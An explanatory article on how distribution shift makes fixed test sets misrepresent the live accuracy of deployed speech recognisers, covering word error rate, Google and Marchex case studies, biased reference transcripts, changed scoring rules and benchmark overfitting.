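# Distribution shift in deployed speech recognition: why fixed test sets stop reflecting live accuracy

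## What does a deployed speech recogniser do, and how is its accuracy measured?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. Phone assistants, dictation apps, video captions and call centres use it. The system that does this, called a recogniser, has usually learned from a large collection of recordings paired with transcripts. After a company deploys a recogniser, the speech it receives keeps changing. Customers ask about products that came out after the training recordings, and they call from new phones over new networks. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of speech a system was trained or tested on and the mix it now receives.

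A drop in live accuracy is hard for the company to notice. A common way to judge a recogniser is to run it on a fixed test set, which is a set of recordings that people transcribed once and engineers reuse to score every later version. Those recordings stay the same while real users' speech changes. How far the test score can differ from live accuracy depends on what happens between the caller speaking and the finished text, and on how the score is calculated.

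### From the microphone to the text

A customer rings a car dealership and says "book a chevy tahoe service" (the Tahoe is a large Chevrolet SUV). The phone's microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the phone samples thousands of times a second. A codec compresses the samples, usually losing some detail. The network carries the compressed data, and equipment at the far end rebuilds an approximation of the original signal.

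*Semi-Supervised Model Training for Unbounded Conversational Speech Recognition* (Walker, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) describes the next steps at Marchex, a company that analyses phone calls between consumers and businesses. Marchex recorded caller and agent on separate channels, at 8,000 samples a second. A speech detector then cut each channel into utterances, usually shorter than five seconds, and rejected silent stretches, voicemail and fax calls, so that only the remaining utterances went to the recogniser.

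That detector is small, but it can greatly affect accuracy because a recogniser cannot transcribe audio that never reaches it. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who work for a dictation-software company, measured this effect in *Beyond Word Error Rate* using 16 whispered English messages and Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI. When Whisper received all of the audio, 1.8% of the words were missing from its output. When a detector named Silero discarded whatever it classed as silence, 44.6% were missing. Sixteen messages from one speaker is a tiny sample, but Silero also did heavy damage on whispered recordings of 107 other people, while a second detector did much less. Leaving the silence in caused a different problem, as the same set-up then wrote stray text for six of ten clips that contained no speech. Changing the detector can therefore make a service better or worse even if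 the recogniser stays the same.

The recogniser first slices the audio into overlapping windows, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and reduces each window to a list of numbers describing its energy at different frequencies. The average word in natural conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). That is about 25 windows per word. The recogniser then looks for the words that best fit the windows.

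A traditional recogniser does this with three separate parts. The acoustic model estimates how well each window matches each of a set of speech units, which are roughly the consonants and vowels as they sound next to particular neighbours. Marchex's first system distinguished 3,500 of these units. The lexicon, or word list, gives the pronunciation of every word the system can output. Marchex's combined a standard pronouncing dictionary with 600 pronunciations from its own line of business. The language model scores how likely a sequence of words is, regardless of the audio. Marchex's predicted each word from the previous two and was trained mainly on transcripts of 1.6 million utterances from Fisher English, a 2004 collection of telephone conversations.

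A search procedure then looks for the text y that maximises P(x | y) × P(y), where x is the audio. The acoustic model and word list supply P(x | y), the probability of the audio given the text, and the language model supplies P(y), the probability of the text.

This division helps explain some errors. The recogniser cannot output a word that is missing from the list, however clearly the caller says it. Even when the word is on the list, the recogniser can choose a similar-sounding one if the language model gives the correct word a low probability. Either fault could turn "chevy tahoe" into "chevy taco", a mistake that Walker and colleagues found in Marchex's transcripts.

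Most current research systems are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network, trained on pairs of audio and transcript, estimates P(y | x) directly. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) surveyed these designs in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*. Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) name one of them, the recurrent neural network transducer, as a dominant choice for products that must show text while the user is still talking (*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*). But Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* that most commercial services still used separate acoustic, word and language models.

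An end-to-end network usually has no word list. It builds its output from letters or short pieces of words, on average about 1.3 pieces per English word, so it might assemble "tahoe" from "ta" and "hoe". It can in principle spell a name that never occurred in its training data, but rare words remain hard because the network also learns which sequences of pieces were common in its training transcripts. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe this as an internal language model, and warn that it biases the output when the new domain differs a lot from the training one. Engineers can replace the language model in a traditional system, but with an end-to-end system they have to add an outside language model and, ideally, estimate the internal one and subtract its influence.

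The newest systems connect a speech-processing network to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and the language model writes the transcript. In March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems for short English recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), had this design. A large language model was trained on text containing far more product names than any set of transcribed audio, but that text also ends at some date.

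### Counting word errors

To score a recogniser, engineers need a reference transcript: the text, usually typed by a person, that they treat as the correct answer for a recording. A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference using the fewest possible edits and counts three kinds of error. S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted (missing) words and I the number of inserted (extra) words. With N words in the reference, the word error rate is

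WER = (S + D + I) / N

For the call to the dealership the alignment looks like this:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | book | a | chevy | tahoe | service |
| Recogniser's output | book | a | chevy | taco | service |
| Error | | | | substitution | |

One error in five words gives a WER of 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors but do not add to N. If a caller says "yes" and the recogniser outputs "guess so then", the transcript has one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word, which gives a WER of 300%.

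The rules for calculating WER can change the result a lot. Kuhn and colleagues give one sentence whose transcript has a WER of 67% if capitals, punctuation and spelling must all match, 56% after a program removes capitals and punctuation, and 0% after fuller clean-up that also standardises British and American spelling, contractions and numbers. The result also depends on the reference transcript. Mansoor and colleagues scored two settings of Google's Gemini recogniser against the script their speaker was reading, and again against what the speaker actually said, including slips and repeats. The setting that tidies up speech had a WER of 3.9% against the script and 4.6% against the spoken words, while the word-for-word setting had 6.9% and 3.7%. The tidying setting therefore did better against the script and the word-for-word setting did better against the spoken words, although the difference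 against the spoken words was small enough to be due to chance. WERs from last year and this year are comparable only if both were calculated using the same rules.

The WER for a whole test set is usually pooled, meaning that total errors are divided by total reference words, so long recordings count for more than short ones. Suppose a test set holds one long call of 1,500 words with 75 errors (5%) and ten short calls of ten words with three errors each (30%). The pooled WER is 105 / 1,600, or 6.6%, while the average of the eleven calls' rates is 27.7%. The pooled figure is close to the long call's 5% even though ten of the eleven calls had a WER of 30%. For this reason, Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, recommend also reporting the spread across recordings, for instance the WER that 95% of them stay below.

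WER also counts every word equally. If the recogniser had written "book the chevy tahoe service", the score would again be 20%, but the error would have done the dealership no harm. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, names made up 183 of 10,776 words. The commercial recogniser Deepgram wrote 81.4% of the name words correctly, against 91.1% of other words, and that gap added only about 0.2 percentage points to its WER. A recogniser could start failing on the names of a company's entire new product range, and its WER could rise by a similarly small amount.

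One proposed alternative to WER is the entity error rate. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses this measure, which is the share of names and key terms in the reference that the recogniser fails to get completely right. Giving important words more weight within WER is hard because, as *KeyASRBench* (2026) points out, nobody can say whether a wrong name should count two, five or ten times as much as a wrong filler word, and the answer would differ between subtitles and in-car controls. WER has stayed the standard partly because there is no agreed alternative.

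### Perplexity and confidence scores

A company can compute WER only for speech that has reference transcripts. Live speech, the audio a deployed recogniser receives from real users, arrives without them. Two other quantities can be computed for an utterance without a human transcript of it.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words, it is P(text) raised to the power −1/N, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word. If that mean is 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Lower is better, and Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite several studies in which a language model's perplexity correlates well with WER. Marchex also used perplexity to screen machine transcripts. Those scoring above 1,000 came from audio such as hold music, phone tones and Spanish menu prompts, which the English recogniser had turned into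 incoherent strings of words. However, a wrong transcript made of common phrases can have a low perplexity.

A confidence score is a recogniser's estimate that its output is correct, for a single word or a whole utterance. One way to compute it is to look at the alternative transcripts the search considered. Confidence is high if nearly all the probability is on transcripts that agree with each other. Walker and colleagues compared such a score with the true WER on hand-transcribed calls. Of the 337 utterances at the most confident setting, at least three quarters had no errors, but the worst had a WER of 100%. The utterances that were almost entirely wrong despite high confidence were Spanish prompts again, or phrases the system got wrong systematically. A recogniser can assign high confidence to the wrong word when it has never encountered the right one.

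### The random-sample assumption

A recogniser learns from a training set, and its developers measure its accuracy on a fixed test set. The test set must stay out of training, because otherwise the score would partly reflect memorisation. Marchex, for example, had about 20,000 hand-transcribed utterances and used 13,000 for training and 7,000 for testing. Customers experience only the recogniser's accuracy on live speech, which is separate from both sets.

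An utterance has audio x and correct text y, and the joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pairing of sound and text occurs. Live speech in a given month has one such distribution, and the speech from which the test recordings came has another. A recogniser's true WER on either is the expected number of errors per utterance divided by the expected number of reference words per utterance. Both expectations depend on P(x, y), so a recogniser has a WER only with respect to a particular distribution. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates for roughly the best systems of 2023–24: 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on phone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

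P(x, y) can change in three ways that matter here.

The sound can change while the words stay the same. Callers still say "book a chevy tahoe service", but a new headset or a different codec changes the audio x that goes with the transcript y, so P(x | y) changes.

What people say can change. For example, when the manufacturer launches a new model, callers begin asking for it by name. Their phones and voices stay the same, but P(y), the frequency of each text, changes.

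The correct text for the same sound can change, which changes P(y | x). Aksënova and colleagues give the example of the musician whose name sounds like "dead mouse" but is written "deadmau5". If a company adopts a similar spelling for its brand, a reference transcript that was correct last year becomes wrong, even though the audio is the same.

The three kinds overlap somewhat, because a change in what people say also changes which text is likely for an ambiguous sound. Once many more callers own Tahoes, for example, a muffled recording that could be "taco" or "tahoe" is more likely than before to be "tahoe". The third kind is best kept for cases where the rules of writing have changed but the speech has not.

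Every test score rests on the usually unstated assumption that the test recordings are a random sample of the speech the system will receive. If they are, the measured WER estimates the live WER with only random sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows but can be large for small sets. For example, one commercial system in the comparison by Mansoor and colleagues had a WER of 30.5% on the 16 whispered messages, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.6% to 55.8%. If the recordings are not a random sample, adding more of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the WER on speech that differs from live speech.

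Many test sets were never a random sample of any product's users. LibriSpeech, one of the most widely used, consists of audiobooks, which hardly anyone needs to transcribe because they are read from existing text. When a test set has the right groups of speakers in the wrong proportions, Aksënova and colleagues suggest reweighting the results. In their example, non-native speakers supply 2% of the test recordings but make up 15% of the real users, so their results should carry 15% of the weight. With illustrative error rates of 5% for native and 20% for non-native speakers, and equal amounts of speech per person, reweighting raises the WER from 5.3% to 7.25% without any change to the recogniser. Reweighting can only rebalance speech that is already in the test set, so it cannot account for speech from a product launched after the recordings were made.

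## How can a fixed test set hide what happens on live speech?

A fixed test set lets engineers compare two versions of a recogniser on the same recordings. Neither can score better because it got easier callers, so even a small difference between them is informative. Some teams also set a pass mark on the test set. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) required a WER of 18% or less on noisy English audio, and the final system had 14.21% on 719 clips. A second run over the same clips gave 14.15%, a difference the paper attributes to small random variations in the server's computation.

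A score on a fixed test set normally stays the same, whatever callers do, until somebody changes the recogniser or the scoring rules.

### The arithmetic of frozen shares

Live speech is a mixture of types, such as different kinds of call or different accents, and a recogniser usually has a different WER on each. The overall WER is the average of these rates, weighted by each type's share of the words. To derive this, suppose that type 1 has N₁ reference words and E₁ errors, type 2 has N₂ and E₂, and so on, with N words in total. Then

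WER = (E₁ + E₂ + …) / N = (N₁/N) × (E₁/N₁) + (N₂/N) × (E₂/N₂) + …

In each term, the first factor is the type's share of the words and the second is the WER for that type. A fixed test set keeps the shares as they were when the company collected the recordings.

In the car dealership example, now with made-up numbers, 80% of the words in the test set come from calls about service appointments (type A) and 20% from orders for parts (type B). After the test set is collected, the manufacturer launches an electric car and people start calling about it (type C). The recogniser does badly on these calls, so the engineers later release an update that improves accuracy on them without affecting the other types.

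| Type of call | Share of test words | Share of live words after the launch | WER before update | WER after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: service appointments | 80% | 50% | 8% | 8% |
| B: orders for parts | 20% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| C: the new electric car | 0% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| **WER on the fixed test set** | | | **9.4%** | **9.4%** |
| **WER on live speech** | | | **14.5%** | **12.5%** |

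The test score is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 15% = 9.4%. Live WER before the update is 0.5 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 14.5%. That is 5.1 points higher than when live speech matched the test set, although the recogniser is as accurate on appointments and parts as it was then. About 1.2 of those points come from parts orders becoming more common relative to appointments. The dealership could have estimated that part of the rise by reweighting its old results. The other 3.9 points come from the electric car, which the old recordings don't mention.

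The update then lowers live WER by two points, but the test score stays at exactly 9.4%. A manager who saw only the test score would conclude that the update was worthless.

The test can also favour a harmful update. Suppose a different update cuts the WER on appointments from 8% to 7% but raises it on electric-car calls from 30% to 35%. Test WER falls from 9.4% to 8.6%, so the dealership would probably release the update, even though live WER rises from 14.5% to 15.0%.

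Live accuracy can also rise while the test score stays the same. If most customers stopped ordering parts by phone, so that appointments grew to 95% of the words and parts orders shrank to 5%, live WER would be about 8.4%, better than the test score. Changes in the shares can also cancel out, leaving live WER the same. The test score doesn't show whether live accuracy has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

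The audio quality of the recordings is also fixed. If appointment callers move to phones with poorer microphones, the WER on live appointment calls may rise above 8%, but the test set won't show the increase because its recordings came from the old phones.

The shares of each type of speech matter more when WER differs more between types, and in practice it differs widely. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, had 156 people with fourteen English accents act out customer-service conversations, and ran twelve openly available recognisers on the 129 hours of speech. Averaged over the recognisers, WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers and 14.8% for Singaporean ones. If a company with only Australian callers expanded until half of the words came from Singaporeans, those averages imply that its WER would rise from 6.2% to 10.5%. Individuals differ even more. In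 *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), one recogniser averaged 9.88% over thirteen speakers, ranging from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the thirteen were between 6% and 8.5%, so a few speakers can greatly change a small test set's average.

The same arithmetic applies to types of word. Names had so little effect on WER in the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues because they made up a small share of the words. Aksënova and colleagues imagine a voicemail service with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong, and point out that almost anyone would prefer one with a WER of 3.5% that gets the phone numbers right.

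Public rankings also fix the share of each kind of speech. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives 50% of the weight to a private set of speech typical of voice assistants, 25% to European Parliament speeches (VoxPopuli) and 25% to company earnings calls. A dealership doesn't transcribe parliamentary speeches, so it can't use the index to estimate its own WER, though the weights may be sensible for ranking general-purpose recognisers.

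### Google's measurements on live speech

Something similar to the dealership example happened at Google. In *Unsupervised Testing Strategies for ASR* (2011), Strope, Beeferman and colleagues studied two mobile phone services: Voice Search, for speaking google.com queries, and Voice Input, for dictating text, much of it short messages to other people. They wanted to know whether new models helped on recent speech, but human transcripts for every period, language and type of phone would have cost far too much.

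Strope and colleagues treated the live recogniser's own output as the correct answer. A recogniser always agrees with itself, so they weakened the systems under test to avoid a circular comparison. To compare acoustic models, they re-ran the live audio with each candidate paired with a deliberately weak language model that scores each word by how common it is and ignores the words around it. The live system had a strong language model. With the weak one, roughly a third of the words differed from the live output.

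Suppose the live recogniser wrote "book a chevy tahoe service". Two candidate acoustic models then transcribe the same audio with a weak language model, which gives them little help from context. The first writes "taco" instead of "tahoe", and the second matches the live transcript. The second has probably extracted more from the sound, because the weak language model could not have supplied "tahoe" from the neighbouring words. Strope and colleagues counted differences from the live transcript in the same way as word errors, but called the result the word difference rate (WDR) because both transcripts come from machines. Here the WDR is 20% for the first candidate and 0% for the second.

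For language models, they reversed the roles and paired each candidate with a weak acoustic model that had about a tenth as many parameters as the live one. The best candidate was the one whose output came closest to the live output despite the poor acoustic information.

To check that WDR tracks real accuracy, they built models of five sizes and scored each by WER on human transcripts and by WDR on several hundred thousand utterances from a single day. The smallest and largest models scored as follows.

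| Models compared | WER, smallest to largest | WDR, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic models, Voice Search | 16.0% to 13.9% | 36.0% to 33.0% |
| Acoustic models, Voice Input | 14.5% to 12.9% | 24.8% to 21.8% |
| Language models, Voice Input | 15.2% to 13.7% | 38.1% to 35.1% |

The correlations between the two measures were high, between 0.98 and 0.99, but each rests on five models that differ only in size. Adding parameters tends to improve a model fairly evenly, and the two measures might agree less closely on a change that helps some callers and hurts others. The day's sample also contained only utterances with above-median confidence scores, which probably excluded many of the unfamiliar words that cause errors when speech shifts.

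Google then updated the Voice Search language model to match recent queries more closely. WDR on recent live speech fell from 30.0% to 28.6%, but WER on the existing test set with human transcripts stayed at 14.6%, so the fixed test did not show the improvement.

Strope and colleagues took this as a sign that the mix of queries might be changing, which is the natural reading. But the test may also have missed some of the gain because of how Google filtered it, not only because of its age. The human-transcribed test left out the 10% of utterances for which four transcription attempts gave four different answers, and many of the difficult utterances involved businesses, popular names and cultural references. An update that helped with recent business names could have made some of its gains on the kind of speech that the test excluded.

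A second experiment tracked change over a 14-month period using two acoustic models of similar size. One was trained on human-transcribed Voice Search recordings available at the start of the period, and the other on untranscribed speech collected in its last three months. The researchers ran both models, with the same weak language model, on live speech from across the period and plotted how WDR changed. Over the 14 months, the live speech matched the old model less well and the recent one better.

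The change in the gap between the two models matters more than its size. The models differed in training method as well as in the age of their data, so a constant gap would have meant little. A gap that changes over time is harder to explain without some change in the audio or in the machine answers. The machine answers are a concern because Google may have updated the live recogniser during those months, which could make later answers resemble the recent model's output for reasons unrelated to callers. Still, this measurement covers more than a year on a live service, which is rare.

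The paper did not establish why the speech had changed. It suggested that Voice Input might have grown relative to Voice Search, which would be a change in shares like the dealership's, but it left the causes to further tests.

WDR can also only rank models. The same language model had a WDR of 38.1% with one weak acoustic model and 25.9% with another two and a half times as large, while its WER on human transcripts was 15.2%. A WDR of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the words are wrong, and a company can't use it to work out how many errors its customers see. If the live recogniser and a candidate make the same mistake, WDR counts it as agreement. Strope and colleagues said they worried about drifting away from reality, and as a separate check they monitored what users did after receiving a transcript.

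They used WDR to test a technique that adjusts the recogniser to each speaker's voice on the real mix of users. The technique had cut errors by 6–10% in relative terms on collections of read speech. Among live users with 20 or fewer recorded utterances, it cut WDR by only about 1%, from 25.7% to 25.4%. For people with more recordings, the cut was about 4–5%. The read-speech collections contained more audio per speaker than many live users had recorded.

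### Reference transcripts that favour the live system

Testing on fresh recordings with human transcripts can also go wrong, as Google's experience shows. Strope and colleagues had seen several sensible improvements fail. When they added well-matched text to a language model, the error rate rose. When they trained an acoustic model on audio from a new recording condition, it did worse on a new test from that condition but better on an old test from a slightly different one.

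They went through the errors by hand and traced the problem to the typists' screens. To save time, Google showed each typist the live recogniser's output and asked for corrections. Pressing return to accept the output was much quicker than typing "home depot in palo alto california" again, and typists sometimes pressed return when the output was wrong.

This biases the comparison in two ways. Suppose the speaker says "book a chevy tahoe service", the live recogniser writes "taco" instead of "tahoe", and the typist accepts it. The live recogniser then gets a WER of 0% on that utterance when it should get 20%, and a new version that correctly writes "tahoe" gets 20% when it should get 0%. The old test was less affected because its typists had started from the output of an older recogniser, whose mistakes were less like those of the current one.

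So a newly transcribed test set can be less fair to an improved recogniser than an old one. In Google's case, this bias had a larger effect than the acoustic change the engineers were trying to measure.

Even human transcripts made with more care contained many errors. Google sent 200,000 Voice Search utterances for two independent transcriptions, this time starting from deliberately poorer machine drafts. Ignoring trivial differences, the two versions agreed for half of the utterances. If each typist is right with probability p and only correct transcripts agree, then p² = 0.5 and p is about 71%. Strope and colleagues believed that their recogniser got more than 70% of whole utterances right, which would make it about as accurate as the people whose transcripts were used to score it. Voice Search was unusually hard to transcribe because the queries were short and had no context to help a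 typist who had never heard of the business.

Speech recognisers still draft the transcripts for some test sets. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set for 15 Indian languages. An existing recogniser, Indic Conformer, drafted the transcripts for four of them (Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili), and other models drafted the rest. A native speaker checked each draft, and independent annotators then validated the transcripts in six further rounds. When the researchers later scored 14 systems on the finished set, Indic Conformer ranked first or second in each of the four languages it had drafted, and between fourth and eighth in the other eleven.

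Biased drafts would produce that pattern. It would also appear if the researchers had chosen Indic Conformer for those four languages because it was already good at them, and the published results aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Six rounds of checking should have removed most of the copied errors, but some may remain where listeners were unsure of a word and deferred to the draft.

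Beck and colleagues avoided the problem by having professionals transcribe everything from scratch. They then used a recogniser to flag the 10% of segments where its output differed from the transcript with the highest confidence. Annotators listened to those segments again without seeing the recogniser's version and found minor mistakes in about 40% of them. A recogniser can thus help find errors in a reference transcript without influencing the corrections.

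### Scores that move because the rules changed

A test score can also change when the recogniser, the recordings and the callers all stay the same. In 2017 the call-analysis company Marchex reported a WER of 14.3% for agents and 17.5% for callers on its test set. *The Marchex 2018 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Hahm, Orife and colleagues, 2018) later gave 10.3% and 13.2% for the same recogniser.

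The company had adopted scoring rules closer to those of other researchers. The old rules counted as errors some differences that hardly matter to a reader. For example, if the reference was "going to" and the recogniser wrote "gonna", they counted one substitution and one deletion. The new rules accept such colloquial forms and "fire stone" for "firestone", are more lenient about half-spoken words, and ignore fillers such as "uh" and "um".

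Hahm and colleagues also built a better acoustic model, which lowered WER to 7.1% for agents and 9.6% for callers.

| | Agents | Callers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recogniser, old rules | 14.3% | 17.5% |
| 2017 recogniser, new rules | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| 2018 recogniser, new rules | 7.1% | 9.6% |

Comparing the 2017 paper's score with the new recogniser's would show an improvement of 7.2 points for agents, but more than half of it would come from the scoring rules. Hahm and colleagues rescored the old recogniser before comparing, so their claimed improvement of 3.2 points for agents and 3.6 for callers is sound. However, the claim is about one fixed test set of 7,000 utterances, and they write that test data change rapidly as new products and businesses appear.

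The effect of the rules is usually smaller than Marchex's four points. Beck and colleagues added their own clean-up script to a standard one, and WER fell by about 0.8 to 1.1 points for every recogniser. That is still enough to hide a one-point drift over a year, or to create the appearance of one.

When Artificial Analysis (2026) released the second version of its index in February, it added the private set of voice-assistant speech, corrected reference transcripts in two public sets, revised the text clean-up and dropped a set of meeting recordings whose transcripts had too many errors to repair. These changes were probably all improvements, but a recogniser's scores from before and after February 2026 cannot be compared directly.

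### From public benchmarks to real calls

Many customers choose a recogniser by its score on public test sets, which come from other people's recordings. When the speech on real calls differs from those recordings, live accuracy can be far from the test score. This gap can exist from the first day, so it is not evidence of drift.

In *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020), Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues at the call-centre company Avaya ran three commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations and on two standard sets of recorded phone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome. The best published word error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome.

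| | Switchboard | CallHome | Real calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser 1 | 11.6% | 17.7% | 17.9% |
| Recogniser 2 | 11.5% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Recogniser 3 | 10.2% | 15.9% | 16.5% |

Real calls were much harder for the recognisers than Switchboard, but on CallHome every recogniser was within one point of its WER on real calls. More surprisingly, the commercial systems had about twice the WER of the published results on the same public recordings. Szymański and colleagues offer two reasons. Researchers usually give their systems audio that people have already cut into utterances, while the commercial systems had to find the speech in five-minute stretches. Research systems also tend to have a language model built from the benchmark's own training text, which a general commercial service lacks.

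The calls came from five lines of business, and the mix of these also affects WER. Recogniser 3 had a WER of 13.7% on calls about one type of insurance and 21.0% on travel bookings, which contained more dates, places, prices and names. If a service moved from an even split between the two to 80% bookings, its WER would rise from 17.3% to 19.5%. The comparison used only 2.2 hours of speech, and nobody else can repeat it because the researchers could not, for legal reasons, release the recordings or name the recognisers.

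Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, but real calls are still harder for them than benchmarks. In early 2026 the lowest word error rate (WER) on the Artificial Analysis index was 2.3%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. *Topic Matching in the Wild* (2026) uses customer-service calls from 11 companies, and the recogniser that transcribed them had a WER of 14.26% on English. The two figures come from different recognisers, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the recordings alone.

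Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, made a fairer comparison by running the same seven recognisers on both kinds of speech. The average WER was 4.1% on the English part of FLEURS, a public set of sentences read aloud in many languages, and 19.9% on recordings of English conversation. Bhogale and colleagues found something similar in India, using unscripted conversations between pairs of people, often on cheap phones with poor connections. Recognisers that did well on FLEURS often did substantially worse on this speech. The best system overall had a WER of 5.0% in Hindi and 24.8% in Maithili.

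Both studies used speakers who had agreed to be recorded for a dataset. So did Beck and colleagues, whose speakers mostly sat in quiet homes and made up names when needed. These recordings are closer to real calls than read sentences, but they include no angry customers and few mentions of newly launched products. It is hard to say whether they make live speech look easier than it is, because role-playing speakers may be clearer, or harder, because companies can adapt a recogniser to their own callers.

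Part of the gap between test and live accuracy comes from how the audio reaches the recogniser. Beck and colleagues cut the same conversations up in three ways before recognition. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 10.7% when people marked the utterances by hand, 15.0% when the Silero detector did it, and 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B stayed between 7.8% and 8.3% in all three cases. A fixed test set of hand-cut utterances would therefore hide a serious weakness in Whisper that Qwen3-ASR mostly lacks. Live captioning also requires the recogniser to produce text before the speaker has finished. Kuhn and colleagues found that commercial services were significantly less accurate in this streaming mode than when they received a complete recording.

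Public test sets also become less reliable as developers tune their systems to them. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) detects this using mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. Many of the transcripts, for instance, leave out an audible "thank you" before "Mr President". A recogniser that transcribes the audio accurately should include those words and lose points, while one that has adapted to the benchmark may leave them out.

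The researchers, from the voice-AI company Hume AI, found 1,113 such mistakes, affecting about 3% of the reference words, and tested 11 open recognisers. The six with the best WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18–30% of the mistakes. Every recogniser with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Some systems filled in numbers that the researchers had silenced in the audio. These behaviours tended to be weaker with synthetic voices modelled on speakers from parliamentary recordings made in June 2026, after all the systems had finished training.

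If 3% of the words in a test set's transcripts are wrong, a model that copies 30% of those mistakes lowers its WER by about 0.9 points, and one that copies 18% lowers it by about 0.5. That is enough to reorder a ranking in which the top six are within half a point of each other. It is far too little to explain a gap of ten points or more between benchmarks and conversation, most of which must come from harder speech and test conditions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the same experiments, concluded that public benchmarks alone may substantially overestimate real-world performance. The conversational results support that conclusion better than the copied mistakes do.

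One response is to keep the test recordings secret. In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added about 30 hours of private English speech from two data suppliers (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The site hides scores for individual private sets so that developers can't tune their models to one of them. Secrecy makes this tuning harder, but private recordings go out of date as fast as public ones. The leaderboard's default average still includes only the public sets, though visitors can add the private ones.

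## How do new products, businesses and uses change what people say?

In 2018 Marchex handled more than a million calls every business day, but Hahm and colleagues did not say how quickly new products and businesses were changing its test data. Measurements at other companies suggest that the effect depends on what changed.

Sometimes callers use a new name. If the car manufacturer in the earlier example calls its electric model the "Kestrio", hardly anyone will have said that word before the launch.

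Sometimes words already in the recogniser's vocabulary become more common. After a fault in a batch of airbags, for example, callers say "airbag" and "recall" much more often.

Sometimes the service also gains a new use. If the dealership starts arranging loans on the same phone line, callers ask things like "what's the rate over four years". Every word is ordinary, but the recogniser's training text may contain few sentences like it.

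Engineers can add a missing name to a list, but when people start using a familiar word differently, they have to update its probability. For a new use of the system, they need examples of whole sentences.

### What callers asked GOOG-411

In 2007 Google launched GOOG-411, a free American phone service for finding businesses. A caller named a city and state, then answered the question "What business name or category?", and the service read out matches from Google Maps. No human operators took over when recognition failed.

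Beaufays (2008) recalled in *Deploying Goog411* that lists of American businesses proved almost useless for teaching a language model to predict those answers, though they seem the natural text to use.

In *Deploying GOOG-411*, Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues (2008) built one language model from databases of businesses and places, one from queries typed into Google Maps, and one from transcribed GOOG-411 calls. They compared how many answers the service correctly accepted at the setting where it wrongly accepted 10%. The typed queries did best of the three, 6 percentage points ahead of the transcribed calls and 33 points ahead of the databases. Combining all the sources beat the typed queries alone by 5 points. Google did not publish the underlying accuracy figures, for competitive reasons.

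The business databases contained official names such as "google inc." and "starbucks coffee", while callers said "google" and "starbucks". A list of businesses also doesn't show how often people ask for each one. Typed queries do, but their frequencies differed somewhat from those of spoken requests. For example, "real estate" was a frequent query on Google Maps but a rare request by phone. Beaufays suggested that people type it to glance at a few properties, which they are unlikely to do by phone while driving.

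The transcribed calls worked nearly as well as the typed queries with orders of magnitude less text, presumably because they matched what callers said. So a dealership needs to do more than load its new catalogue into the recogniser, because customers may drop half of the official name or just ask about "the new electric one".

GOOG-411's callers changed too. Shortly before the official launch, Google stopped advertising, and most of the remaining callers were regular users for whom the service worked well. The share of calls that ended with a connection to a business, or with its details sent by text message, peaked. At the launch, traffic jumped and that share fell sharply. Bacchiani and colleagues attribute the fall to newcomers who were trying out the service and didn't care about completing a call.

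### Stale probabilities on an adequate word list

Google's later Voice Search service also used language models trained on typed queries. Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues tested whether old queries still helped (*Query Language Modeling for Voice Search*, 2010). Their test set was a random sample of 10,000 queries from September to December 2008. They trained one model on the last 230 billion words of queries before that period, and another on a much larger collection that also included older queries. Both models predicted each word from the previous two and had a vocabulary of one million words.

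| | Latest 230 billion words | Larger, older collection |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before pruning | 121 | 132 |
| Perplexity after pruning | 205 | 209 |
| Out-of-vocabulary rate | 0.77% | 0.73% |

The out-of-vocabulary rate is the share of spoken or typed words missing from the recogniser's word list. Pruning deletes most of the word sequences stored in a language model to make it small enough for a live recogniser.

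More training text normally improves a language model, but here the model trained on the larger collection had 9% higher perplexity. One explanation is that people's queries had changed, and the older ones made the model worse at predicting what people were typing in late 2008.

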